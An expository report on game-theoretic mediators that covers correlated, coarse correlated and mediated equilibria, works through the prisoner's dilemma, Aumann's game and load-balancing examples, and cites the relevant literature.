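# Correlated and mediated equilibria, and what a trusted mediator adds to strategic games

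## What a mediator is and the games it is asked to improve

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that helps players reach outcomes they could not sustain on their own. Some mediators only give advice. The theory of such mediators goes back to a 1974 paper by Robert Aumann, in which players base their choices on random events that each of them observes only in part. No mediator explicitly appears in that paper. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, explain that later restatements of the idea introduced the third party who privately suggests an action to each player.

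Other mediators play the game on behalf of players who give them the right to do so. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, give brokers and routers as simple examples. They trace the general theory to a 2006 paper by Monderer and Tennenholtz, and a special case to 1976 work by Kalai and Rosenthal.

Both kinds of mediator address situations in which players who each choose sensibly but separately can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one.

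### Two games

A strategic game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. All players choose at once, without seeing what the others do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
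|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns more by defecting whatever the column player does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action earns more whatever the other players choose. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

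Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. A player who switched alone to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, considers this stability a very weak guarantee. It holds only if everyone else sticks to the plan, and it does not cover joint moves, since two defectors who switched together would each gain 1.

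*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) adapts a second game from Aumann's paper. The row player chooses between a1 and a2, and the column player chooses between b1 and b2.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **a2** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Neither player has a dominated action. The row player prefers a1 against b1 (5 over 4) and a2 against b2 (1 over 0). The column player prefers b1 against a1 (1 over 0) and b2 against a2 (5 over 4). So (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) are both Nash equilibria. Each has a total payoff of 6, with 5 going to the row player in the first and to the column player in the second.

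There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, such as a fair coin toss between a1 and a2, and each player draws independently of the other. The row player is willing to mix only if both rows give the same expected payoff. If the column player chooses b1 with probability q, then a1 gives 5q on average and a2 gives 4q + (1 − q), which are equal only at q = 1/2. The same calculation for the column player shows that the row player must choose a1 with probability 1/2. Each cell then occurs with probability 1/4, and each player expects (5 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, for a total of 5. There is no fourth equilibrium, because each player has a single best reply to any action the other takes for certain, so either both players mix or neither does.

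The highest total payoff in any Nash equilibrium of Aumann's game is therefore 6. The cell (a2, b1) has a total of 8, but it is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their own payoff from 4 to 5 by switching actions if the other does not.

The two games have different problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium. In Aumann's game, the row player prefers (a1, b1) to the cell worth 4 to each, and the column player prefers (a2, b2). Because the players choose separately, they can't know which of these equilibria to expect, and if they play the mixed equilibrium instead, they both get nothing a quarter of the time. The mixed equilibrium is the only one that both players like less than the (4, 4) cell.

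The feasible payoffs of a game limit what a third party could hope to achieve. They are the combinations of expected payoffs that some probability distribution over the game's cells yields, including correlated distributions. In Aumann's game, (3, 3) is feasible because it is the average of (5, 1) and (1, 5), while (5, 5) is not, because no cell's payoffs total more than 8.

A player's security level is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, call it the maxmin value or safety level. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, which a player secures by defecting. In Aumann's game it is also 1 for each player. The row player gets at least 1 from a2, the column player gets at least 1 from b1, and mixing in the other action only lowers the guarantee. If both play these safe actions, they get (4, 4), but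 a player who expects the other to play safe does better by switching actions. Security levels limit what a mediator can do, because a player who is free to stay out can always guarantee that much alone.

### What a third party may be able to do

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, describe a continuum of authority from impotence to dictatorship. Near the impotent end is a third party who can only propose a plan publicly. The players will follow the plan only if it is a Nash equilibrium, so the third party can at best pick the best one. A public coin toss helps a little. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, uses the payoffs in the second table to show that the players could agree on (a1, b1) after heads and (a2, b2) after tails. Neither gains by breaking the agreement once the coin has landed. Each expects 3, so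 the coin evens out the split but leaves the total at 6.

A recommending mediator adds privacy by drawing a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and telling each player only their own part. It cannot make anyone follow its recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow when the others do. In Aumann's game, the best correlated equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 3.33. Recommendations don't help in the prisoner's dilemma because no player would follow one to play a dominated action.

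Players need to trust this kind of mediator with fairly little, because each still chooses their own action. They have to believe that it draws from the announced distribution and keeps each suggestion private. They also have to expect one another to follow the suggestions, which people don't always do. In an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich that Forges and Ray describe, people playing a game of chicken followed about 75% of the recommendations drawn from a correlated equilibrium.

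A mediator's advice can be bad for the players even when each has reason to follow it. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) considers mediators that are inept or self-interested, and compares a game's worst correlated equilibrium with its worst Nash equilibrium. In Aumann's game, suppose the mediator draws (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2) with equal probability. Neither player can gain by disobeying, but each expects only 2, less than the 2.5 they would get if they randomized independently.

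When players have private information, a mediator can hear from them before advising. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) models this with one informed party and one decision-maker. The informed party reports privately to the mediator, who then suggests an action that the decision-maker is free to ignore. This requires a third party whom both sides regard as neutral and trustworthy. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) specifies what this involves in disputes between states. The mediator is unbiased, meets each side privately and keeps what it hears confidential. It must also be able to commit to walking out in some circumstances, since otherwise a weak party could safely pretend to be strong. If the players have no private information, they have nothing to report, and the theory reduces to correlated equilibrium, as Myerson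 observes.

An acting mediator plays for every player who delegates to it, following a rule that is fixed and known in advance, while the others play for themselves. The rule can depend on who has delegated, so the mediator can threaten players who don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate when both players delegate and defect on behalf of a lone delegator, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A mediated equilibrium is a rule under which delegating is a best response for every player when all the others delegate. Davis and colleagues note that any correlated equilibrium can serve as a mediated one, but not every mediated equilibrium is a correlated one.

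A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker arrangement in between. In Forges and Ray's account, each player either commits to a random device before learning what it will choose, or picks an action alone. The device acts for those who commit, but it cannot change its behaviour to punish someone who stays out.

Ashlagi and colleagues, writing on auctions, stress that their mediator takes the game as given and cannot stop anyone from playing directly. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer instead writes the rules of a new game. Delegating to a mediator requires more trust than listening to its advice, because the player gives up the move and has to rely on the mediator to follow its rule even when carrying out a threat hurts the players it acts for. In an auction, for example, a mediator could punish outsiders by entering very high bids for its own clients. Ashlagi and colleagues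 consider such mediators unrealistic, and look instead for ones under which a client who reports honestly never makes a loss, whatever the outsiders do.

A dictator picks the cell with the highest total payoff, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 in Aumann's game. Arbitration, as Goltsman and colleagues use the word, comes close to this, because the parties enter it voluntarily but courts then enforce the decision. Here the players have to trust the third party's aims as well as its honesty, because they have no move left to protect even their security levels.

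A third party with more power can do at least as well, since it can always decline to use the extra power. How much it gains varies widely from game to game. Hörner and colleagues find that in their model of conflict, a mediator who can only recommend prevents war just as often as an arbitrator who can enforce. But Davis and colleagues give an example in which advising, acting and dictating all achieve different results.

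Two people each have a computing job, one of size 1 and one of size about 2.41, and each job must go to one of two machines. A machine's delay is proportional to its load, and the second machine is about 3.62 times as slow as the first. To minimise total delay weighted by job size, a dictator would send the small job to the slow machine and the large job to the fast one, for a total of about 9.45. But the owner of the small job would wait 3.62 on the slow machine, against 3.41 if both jobs shared the fast one. Each owner does better on the fast machine whatever the other does, so no advice can persuade either to use the slow one, and the best correlated equilibrium gives a weighted total of about 11.66. Based on the ratios that Davis and colleagues report, the best acting mediator lowers this to about 10.45, a little over halfway to the optimum.

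Money does not fit neatly on this scale. Tennenholtz describes a mediator whose only power is that players believe its promises to pay. In his example, two agents choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and a service loses half its value if both use it. The mediator promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. With these promises, agent 1 does better with the fast service whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore chooses the fast service and agent 2 the slow one, so the mediator pays nothing.

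However, a mediator can bring about an outcome this way without paying anything only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not one, so to get it the mediator would actually have to pay each player at least 1, the amount each gives up by not defecting.

This report first covers proofs of what these powers make possible for ideal players, then protocols and systems that can replace a mediator. It then turns to experiments on what actual players do, first people, then learning agents and language models.

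## Correlated equilibrium, where the mediator only recommends

The partly observed random events in Aumann's 1974 paper can be simple. In his game from the second table above, for example, chance might pick one of three states, A, B or C, with equal probability. The row player learns only whether the state is A, and the column player learns only whether it is C. The row player chooses a1 in state A and a2 otherwise, while the column player chooses b2 in state C and b1 otherwise. State A leads to (a1, b1), B to (a2, b1) and C to (a2, b2), so the players never play (a1, b2), where both get nothing.

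Forges and Ray work through the same three-state device in a larger game from Aumann's paper, with three actions for each player. In that game, the device gives each player 5 on average, while no Nash equilibrium gives either of them more than 14/3.

A mediator who privately recommends actions can replace the random event without making players less willing to obey. A player who would not switch actions after learning more about the state has no reason to switch after learning only which action to take, because the recommendation averages over cases in which that action was already best. Private recommendations can therefore produce every outcome that partly observed events can.

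### When obeying pays

Write μ(a, b) for the probability that the mediator draws the cell (a, b), and u(a, b) for the row player's payoff there. The distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a that the mediator might recommend to the row player and every alternative a′,

Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summed over the column player's actions b,

and if the matching condition holds for the column player. These are the obedience inequalities. The bracket is what the row player gains by obeying instead of switching to a′ when the column player has received b. A player who hears a should really weigh each b by its conditional probability, which is μ(a, b) divided by the total probability of a. Since that divisor is the same positive number throughout, dropping it doesn't change the sign. In a game with more players, b stands for the actions of everyone else.

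In Aumann's game, the mediator puts probability 1/3 on every cell except (a1, b2). If it recommends a1, the row player knows that the column player was told b1, so obeying gives 5 and switching gives 4. If it recommends a2, the column player is equally likely to have been told b1 or b2. Obeying then gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and switching to a1 gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the row player gains nothing by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to the column player, with b2 in the role of a1 and b1 in the role of a2. The expected total payoff is (6 + 8 + 6)/3 = 20/3, or about 6.67, compared with 6 in the best Nash equilibrium and 8 in the best cell.

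This depends on the mediator keeping each player's recommendation private from the other. A row player who knew that the draw was (a2, b1) would switch to a1 and get 5. The row player follows the recommendation a2 only because, as far as they know, the column player might choose b2.

The mediator can't do better. By obeying a2, the row player loses 1 when the draw is (a2, b1) and gains 1 when it is (a2, b2), so the mediator must draw (a2, b2) at least as often as (a2, b1). By the same reasoning for the column player and b1, it must also draw (a1, b1) at least as often as (a2, b1). The probability of (a2, b1), whose payoffs total 8, is therefore at most 1/3. No other cell's total exceeds 6, so the expected total is at most 6 + 2 × 1/3 = 20/3.

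The obedience inequalities are linear in the probabilities μ(a, b). If two distributions satisfy them, so does any weighted average, so the set of correlated equilibria is convex. The set is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Expected total payoff is linear in the same probabilities, so finding the correlated equilibrium that maximises it is a linear program, a standard kind of problem with fast algorithms.

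Nash equilibria lack this structure because the players mix independently, so each μ(a, b) must be the product of two unknown probabilities. Aumann's game has three isolated Nash equilibria, and tossing a coin between two of them does not give a fourth. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), which proposes a stricter version of correlated equilibrium, describes the original concept as much easier to compute than Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium.

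Ashlagi and colleagues use a 1999 result by Peeters and Potters that lists the corners of the polytope for two-by-two games with two Nash equilibria on a diagonal. The polytope for Aumann's game has five corners. Three are the Nash equilibria, one is the distribution just described, and the last is the harmful distribution from the previous section, which gives each player only 2.

### Correlated equilibrium with no mediator present

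Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, derived the same distributions without a mediator. His model has a finite set of states of the world, each specifying everything the players might be unsure about, including every player's action. Each player knows their own action and has some information about the state. The players are Bayesian-rational, meaning that each chooses the action that maximises their expected payoff given what they know. They also share a common prior, a single probability distribution over states, which each player updates on their own information. Aumann proved that the actions of such players, as a function of the state, form a correlated equilibrium.

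The proof is short. In every situation where the row player chooses a, a does at least as well on average as a′, or a rational player would have switched. Weighting each comparison by the situation's probability under the common prior and adding them up gives the obedience inequality for a and a′. The converse also holds, since the action profiles of any correlated equilibrium can serve as the states, with each player knowing only their own action.

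Each player in this model picks a definite action rather than randomizing, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that action. Aumann's proof covers finitely many states, and he left open whether an infinite version would run into difficulties. *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves the correspondence in both directions in a measure-theoretic setting, for common priors concentrated on states where the players are rational and have common belief in one another's rationality.

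Nash equilibrium requires players to know more than they do in the 1987 model, where they need not know one another's beliefs about how the game will go. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) summarises a 1995 result by Aumann and Brandenburger that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each knows what the other believes and that the other is rational.

The common prior is the controversial part. Aumann defended it by arguing that people can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what they themselves should like, and that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different estimates. He also showed how little the equilibrium concept rules out without this assumption. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins the other loses, and careful play gives the row player 1 and the column player −1. Yet if the players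 can have different priors, both can expect to win 3. Each believes they will outguess the other two times in three, and given those beliefs neither wants to change strategy.

In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) show that common knowledge of rationality by itself implies correlated rationalizability, which is equivalent to a refined version of correlated equilibrium with differing priors.

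Faruk Gul's objection, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, is about what a prior represents. It might describe the players' beliefs at some earlier time, before they received their information. But nothing in Bayesian theory requires those earlier beliefs to agree, and the players would also have needed beliefs about their own future choices. Alternatively, the prior might be only a mathematical device for representing the players' current beliefs about each other's actions and beliefs. In that case there was no earlier stage at which the players could have agreed, so it is unclear what it means to assume that they did.

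Aumann replied in 1998. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes him as saying that the common prior assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only." He argued that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If players with the same information always have the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule, a common prior exists whether or not they ever held it.

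Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers this reply purely formal, because its first premise already amounts to the common prior. He also points to sports betting, where people with the same information seem to disagree all the time. He thinks a common prior more plausibly comes from shared culture or community than from rationality. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to explain what the assumption means in situations that have no earlier stage, by characterising two local versions of it.

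In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) give a different defence of correlated equilibrium, based on betting. They ask which strategies would let an outsider make a sure profit from the players as a group. They show that the strategies free of this risk, including the risk from players betting on outguessing each other, are exactly those that occur with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

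Gul's objection is strongest against the claim that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium on their own. It matters much less when a mediator that everyone trusts announces its distribution. The players then agree on the probabilities of the recommendations because they all heard the same announcement, and disagreement about anything else does not affect the obedience inequalities.

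### How much advice can be worth

Ashlagi and colleagues use two ratios to measure the benefit of a recommending mediator in games without negative payoffs. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in a Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the highest total in any cell of the payoff table divided by the highest in a correlated equilibrium, so it measures what the players lose because the mediator can't compel them. Aumann's game has a mediation value of (20/3)/6 = 10/9 and an enforcement value of 8/(20/3) = 6/5.

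In two-by-two games the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. Ashlagi and colleagues show that it can get arbitrarily close to 4/3 by replacing each 5 in Aumann's game with x and each 4 with x − 1. The best Nash equilibrium then has a total payoff of x + 1, and the same three-cell distribution gives 4x/3. For large x, the middle cell's total is almost twice that of either Nash cell, but the mediator can still recommend it only a third of the time, so the ratio approaches 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4/3.

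The limit no longer holds if one player has a third action or if there is a third player. The following game has three players with two actions each. Each row is an action of the first player, and each column is a pair of actions, one for the second player and one for the third.

| | b1, c1 | b2, c1 | b1, c2 | b2, c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **a2** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

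In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the second and third players choose (b1, c1), and all three players get nothing. Neither the second nor the third player can gain by deviating alone. Randomizing independently doesn't help, because the second player is willing to mix only if the first chooses a1 with probability 3/7, while the third is willing only if that probability is 1/2.

A mediator can draw one of the four cells in the two middle columns, each with equal probability. The second and third players then always move together, but neither learns what the first will do. No player gains by disobeying, and the expected total is (2 + 2 + 8 + 5)/4 = 4.25. Since the best Nash total is zero, the ratio of the two totals is infinite.

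With two players, a Nash total can't be zero unless every payoff is zero, so Ashlagi and colleagues need a different construction. They use a game with two actions for one player and three for the other, in which one cell gives the row player a very large payoff. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the column player chooses that cell's column so rarely that the large payoff adds almost nothing to the total, whatever its size. A mediator can recommend the cell with a small probability ε while the payoff grows like 1/(4ε²), which adds about 1/(4ε) to the expected total. That contribution grows without limit as ε shrinks.

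These are the best cases for a mediator, and they depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in Aumann's game changes nobody's incentives but lowers the mediation value from 1.11 to about 1.003. In many familiar games, advice is worth nothing. Forges and Ray list two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a standard model of competing firms with linear demand and constant marginal costs, where the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

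Ashlagi and colleagues also study congestion games, in which players choose among facilities and each player's payoff depends on how many others use the same one. The mediation value is 1 when there are two players and facility payoffs never rise with crowding. With any number of players and two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly with crowding, it is at most about 1.62, though the highest value they found in an example is 9/8.

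The enforcement value has no upper limit, even in two-by-two games. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table it is 2, because mutual cooperation gives a total payoff of 4 and the only correlated equilibrium gives 2. If mutual cooperation gives each player x instead of 2, and defecting against a cooperator gives x + 1, the enforcement value is x.

Even without dominated actions, the best correlated equilibrium can be far better than any Nash equilibrium and still fall far short of the optimum. In one three-player congestion game, a player who has the first facility to themselves earns 1/ε², but the other two must then share the second and get nothing. A player will follow a recommendation to use the second facility only if they think it likely enough that they will be alone there. Being alone there earns only 2ε more than joining the other two on the first, and this small gain has to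 outweigh the risk of sharing. As ε shrinks, the best Nash total stays below 13, while the best correlated total grows without limit but never exceeds 1/ε, far below the optimum of 1/ε².

### Dominated actions and a mediator who controls timing

In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator never recommends a strictly dominated action. Suppose that, whatever the column player does, a′ gives the row player more than a does. Then every difference u(a, b) − u(a′, b) is negative. If the mediator recommends a with positive probability, at least one of these differences has a positive weight and none has a negative weight, so the weighted sum is negative and the obedience inequality fails.

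This is why mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

The argument assumes that when one player disobeys, the other player's action stays the same, as it must if both choose at once. Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, drops this assumption. His mediator decides who moves when, visits the players one at a time, recommends an action at each visit and sees what the player does. The mediator still can't force anyone to act, and no player signs a contract or hands over their move. Salcedo illustrates this with an example adapted from work by Nishihara in the 1990s, in which a lawyer attends both prisoners' meetings with the prosecutor. The lawyer advises a prisoner to confess if the other has already confessed, and to stay silent if not.

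Suppose the mediator picks the order with a fair coin and keeps it secret. It tells the first player to cooperate, and gives the second the same advice if the first complied. With the payoffs in the first table, a player who obeys gets 2. A player who defects is equally likely to have moved first or second. If they moved first, the mediator tells the other player to defect and both get 1. If they moved second, the other player has already cooperated and the defector gets 3. The average payoff from defecting is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as from obeying, so neither player gains by defecting. The threat is also credible, because a player told to defect would want to do so anyway.

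If defecting against a cooperator gave 3.1 instead of 3, the plan would fail. Salcedo's general condition is that the gain from defecting alone must not exceed what each player loses when both defect instead of both cooperating. In another of his examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 5, and lone defection gives the defector 9. Defecting then averages (5 + 9)/2 = 7, which is more than 6, so this mediator can't secure cooperation. If each player also has an action that leaves a defector with 0, the average drops to 4.5 and cooperation becomes possible, provided that the punishing player is willing to use that action. Salcedo shows that some beliefs about what the other player did would make the punisher willing.

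The mediator has to hide anything that would reveal the order of moves, such as the time of the visit, because a player who knew that they were moving second would defect and take 3. Salcedo proves that a mediator of this kind can produce any outcome that players in a one-off game could reach under some arrangement of moves and information, without binding agreements, delegation or side payments. These outcomes include every correlated equilibrium, since the mediator can always decline to react.

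### Committing before seeing the advice

Players can also get more from a mediator if they are willing to commit themselves, as in the coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial proposed in 1978. A distribution qualifies if each player does best by committing to follow the device's recommendation before it is drawn, given that the others also commit. Forges and Ray illustrate the concept with Moulin and Vial's example.

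| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom for the row player, and Left strictly dominates Centre for the column player. Once those two actions are eliminated, Top is better than Middle and Left is better than Right. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (Top, Left), which gives each player a payoff of 3.

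Suppose a device chooses one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. If both players accept it, each expects a payoff of 4, since the row player's expected payoff is (3 + 7 + 2)/3 and the column player gets the same numbers in a different order. A row player who declines faces each column with probability 1/3 and expects at most 8/3, from playing Top or Middle. The same is true for the column player. Both therefore accept and do better than in any correlated equilibrium.

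The same distribution would fail if the mediator only gave advice. A row player told to play Bottom would know that the column player was about to choose Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. Commitment prevents players from backing out after an unlucky draw. They therefore compare the device's expected payoff with that of their best fixed action, and the good draws make up for the bad ones.

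The row player's condition is Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0 for every a′, now summed over both a and b. This adds up the obedience inequalities for all the recommendations the player might receive, so every correlated equilibrium satisfies it. The gain can matter in economic models. Forges and Ray cite 2014 work by Moulin and colleagues on a class of games that includes competition between two firms and the provision of public goods. In these games, advice adds nothing to Nash equilibrium, but coarse correlated equilibria bring substantial improvements.

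Commitment of this kind doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. When a player has only two actions, the terms in which the device picks a′ are zero, so the sum reduces to the obedience inequality for the other action. The two concepts therefore coincide whenever every player has two actions. If the device always chose mutual cooperation, a player who accepted it would get 2, but one who declined could defect against a partner bound to cooperate and get 3. To deter this, the device would have to play differently for a player whose partner declined.

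## Mediated equilibrium, where the mediator plays for those who delegate

Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator can react when a player does not delegate. Before the game, it publishes a table with one entry for every group of players that might delegate. Each entry is a probability distribution over that group's joint actions. All players then decide at the same time whether to delegate or to choose an action themselves. The mediator sees who has delegated, looks up the entry for that group, draws a joint action from it and plays it for them.

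Davis and colleagues write ψ_T for the table's entry for a group T. The table is a mediated equilibrium if delegating is every player's best response when the others delegate. The table has three entries for two players, one for the pair and one for each player alone, and more than a million entries for 20 players.

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's general model, players can also send the mediator messages for it to act on. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports their finding that these messages are unnecessary, because a "minimal" mediator, which is told only who has delegated, can produce any mediated equilibrium. Players can't pretend to delegate and then choose their own action, because the mediator makes the move.

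The first section's mediator for the prisoner's dilemma gives each player a third action, delegating. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives the row player 3, 1 and 2 in the three columns. Cooperating gives 2, 0 and 0, which is less in every column. Defecting gives 3, 1 and 1, which is the same as delegating in the first two columns and less in the third. Delegating therefore weakly dominates both other actions. It never does worse than either and sometimes does better, so a player can delegate without being confident that the other will.

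In the lecture notes *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, which draw on Myerson's textbook, Narahari (2012) describes the same table as a contract. Each player decides whether to sign, and the contract specifies what each possible set of signatories will play. The mathematics is the same whether a court or a piece of software enforces the contract.

### What an acting mediator can achieve

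A mediator can achieve a feasible payoff combination in a mediated equilibrium exactly when it gives every player at least their security level.

One direction is quick. A player who stays out can always guarantee their security level, so nobody will delegate for less.

For the other direction, the mediator needs a threat that holds a player who stays out down to their security level. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, provides one. It concerns two players with opposed interests, so treat everyone except the player in question as a single opponent who wants that player's payoff to be as low as possible. The theorem then gives

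max over σ of min over b of u(σ, b) = min over τ of max over a of u(a, τ).

Here u is the player's expected payoff, a is one of their actions and σ is one of their mixed strategies. A combination of actions for all the other players is b, and τ is a probability distribution over such combinations. The left side is the security level. The right side is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to if they commit to a τ and the player then picks the best reply without seeing which b is drawn.

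In the mediator's table, the entry for the group of all players can be any distribution over the game's cells that gives each player at least their security level. The entry for the group of everyone except player i is the distribution τ that is worst for i. A player who stays out alone then gets at most their security level, and one who delegates gets at least that, so delegating is a best response when everyone else delegates. Equilibrium requires only that no single player gains by deviating, so the remaining entries can be anything, which for 20 players means all but 21 of about a million.

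Narahari proves both directions and notes that the achievable payoffs form a closed, convex set.

With three or more players, the punishers have to draw their actions jointly. Suppose one player chooses between A and B while two opponents each choose H or T. A gives the player 1 unless both opponents choose H, and B gives 1 unless both choose T. The player can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin between A and B. A mediator acting for both opponents can hold the player to 1/2 by playing H for both or T for both with equal probability. If the opponents tossed separate coins, they would both choose H only a quarter of the time, and the player would get 3/4. No independent mixing holds the player below 3/4, because the chances of two Hs and of two Ts can't both exceed 1/4. The player must not see the mediator's draw before moving, or they would pick the safe action and get 1 every time.

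*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) uses the same threshold for a mediator that also handles money. The mediator, backed by legal enforcement, offers each player a prescribed strategy together with a payment, and the player accepts or declines the whole package. A player accepts if the expected payoff, net of the payment, is at least the minimax value. The paper calls this value a pessimistic estimate of what the player would get after declining, since it assumes that everyone else would then play to hurt that player.

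In Aumann's game from the first section, both security levels are 1, so a mediator can achieve the outcome that gives each player 4. It plays (a2, b1) if both players delegate, a1 if only the row player does, and b2 if only the column player does.

| | b1 | b2 | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **a2** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Delegate** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

A player who stops delegating while the other delegates gets at most 1 instead of 4. When both delegate, their expected total payoff is 8, the highest in any cell, compared with 20/3 under the best mediator that can only recommend. But delegating no longer dominates the other actions, and it is attractive only to a player who expects the other to delegate too. If the column player chooses b2, for example, the row player gets 0 by delegating and 1 by playing a2.

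The security levels also determine when an acting mediator does not reach the optimum. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model two firms choosing which AI agents to deploy in a contract negotiation. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. In the only Nash equilibrium, both firms use cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest available.

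An acting mediator can't quite match the total payoff under the ban. The second firm can guarantee itself 3.90 by using a cheap model with the tool, so it won't delegate for 3.85. The mediator has to make up the difference, and it reduces the total least by having the first firm use its expensive model about 5% of the time. The total is then about 8.46. In this game, the freedom to stay out lowers the two firms' combined payoff by only about 0.01.

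### Sharing out delays

Davis and colleagues study games in which we can measure how close an acting mediator comes to the optimum. Each player has a job and picks a machine for it, and each machine's delay never falls as the total size of its jobs grows. The social cost is the sum of the delays, weighted by job size. Players want low delays, so a player's security level is the lowest expected delay that the player can guarantee.

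In one of their examples, n jobs of equal size share two machines. A job on the first machine always takes 1 + ε, slightly more than 1. A job on the second takes no time unless all n jobs use it, in which case each takes 1. Each job's owner does better on the second machine whatever the others do, so all the owners choose it regardless of any advice, and the total time is n.

The mediator picks one job at random for the first machine and sends the rest to the second. The total wait is 1 + ε, the lowest possible, and each owner expects to wait (1 + ε)/n. If any owner doesn't delegate, the mediator sends all the delegated jobs to the second machine, and an owner who didn't delegate waits at least 1 on either machine.

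The same method works whenever jobs have equal size, whatever the delays are. These games are symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends on which actions people choose and not on who chooses them. The mediator can take a cell with the highest total payoff W and shuffle the players' roles in it at random. The total stays at W, so each of the n players expects W/n. In any Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least the common security level v, since anyone below v would switch to their safe strategy. Some Nash equilibrium exists, so W is at least nv and W/n is at least v. By the characterization above, the random shuffle is a mediated equilibrium, so a mediator can achieve the optimum in every symmetric game.

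Advice alone can lead to much worse outcomes. Davis and colleagues show that with equal jobs, the best correlated equilibrium can be up to 4/3 times as bad as the optimum if delays are proportional to load, and up to n times as bad otherwise.

The method fails when jobs differ in size, because swapping a large job with a small one changes the total. In the two-job example from the first section, the small job's owner won't delegate if the mediator always plays the optimum, because the job would wait 3.62 on the slow machine instead of 3.41 on the fast one. The mediator can compensate by swapping the jobs about 8% of the time. The small job then waits 3.62 in about 92% of draws and 1 in the rest, an average of 3.41, so its owner has no reason to leave. However, putting the large job on the slow machine greatly increases the weighted total, which averages about 10.45 instead of the optimal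 9.45.

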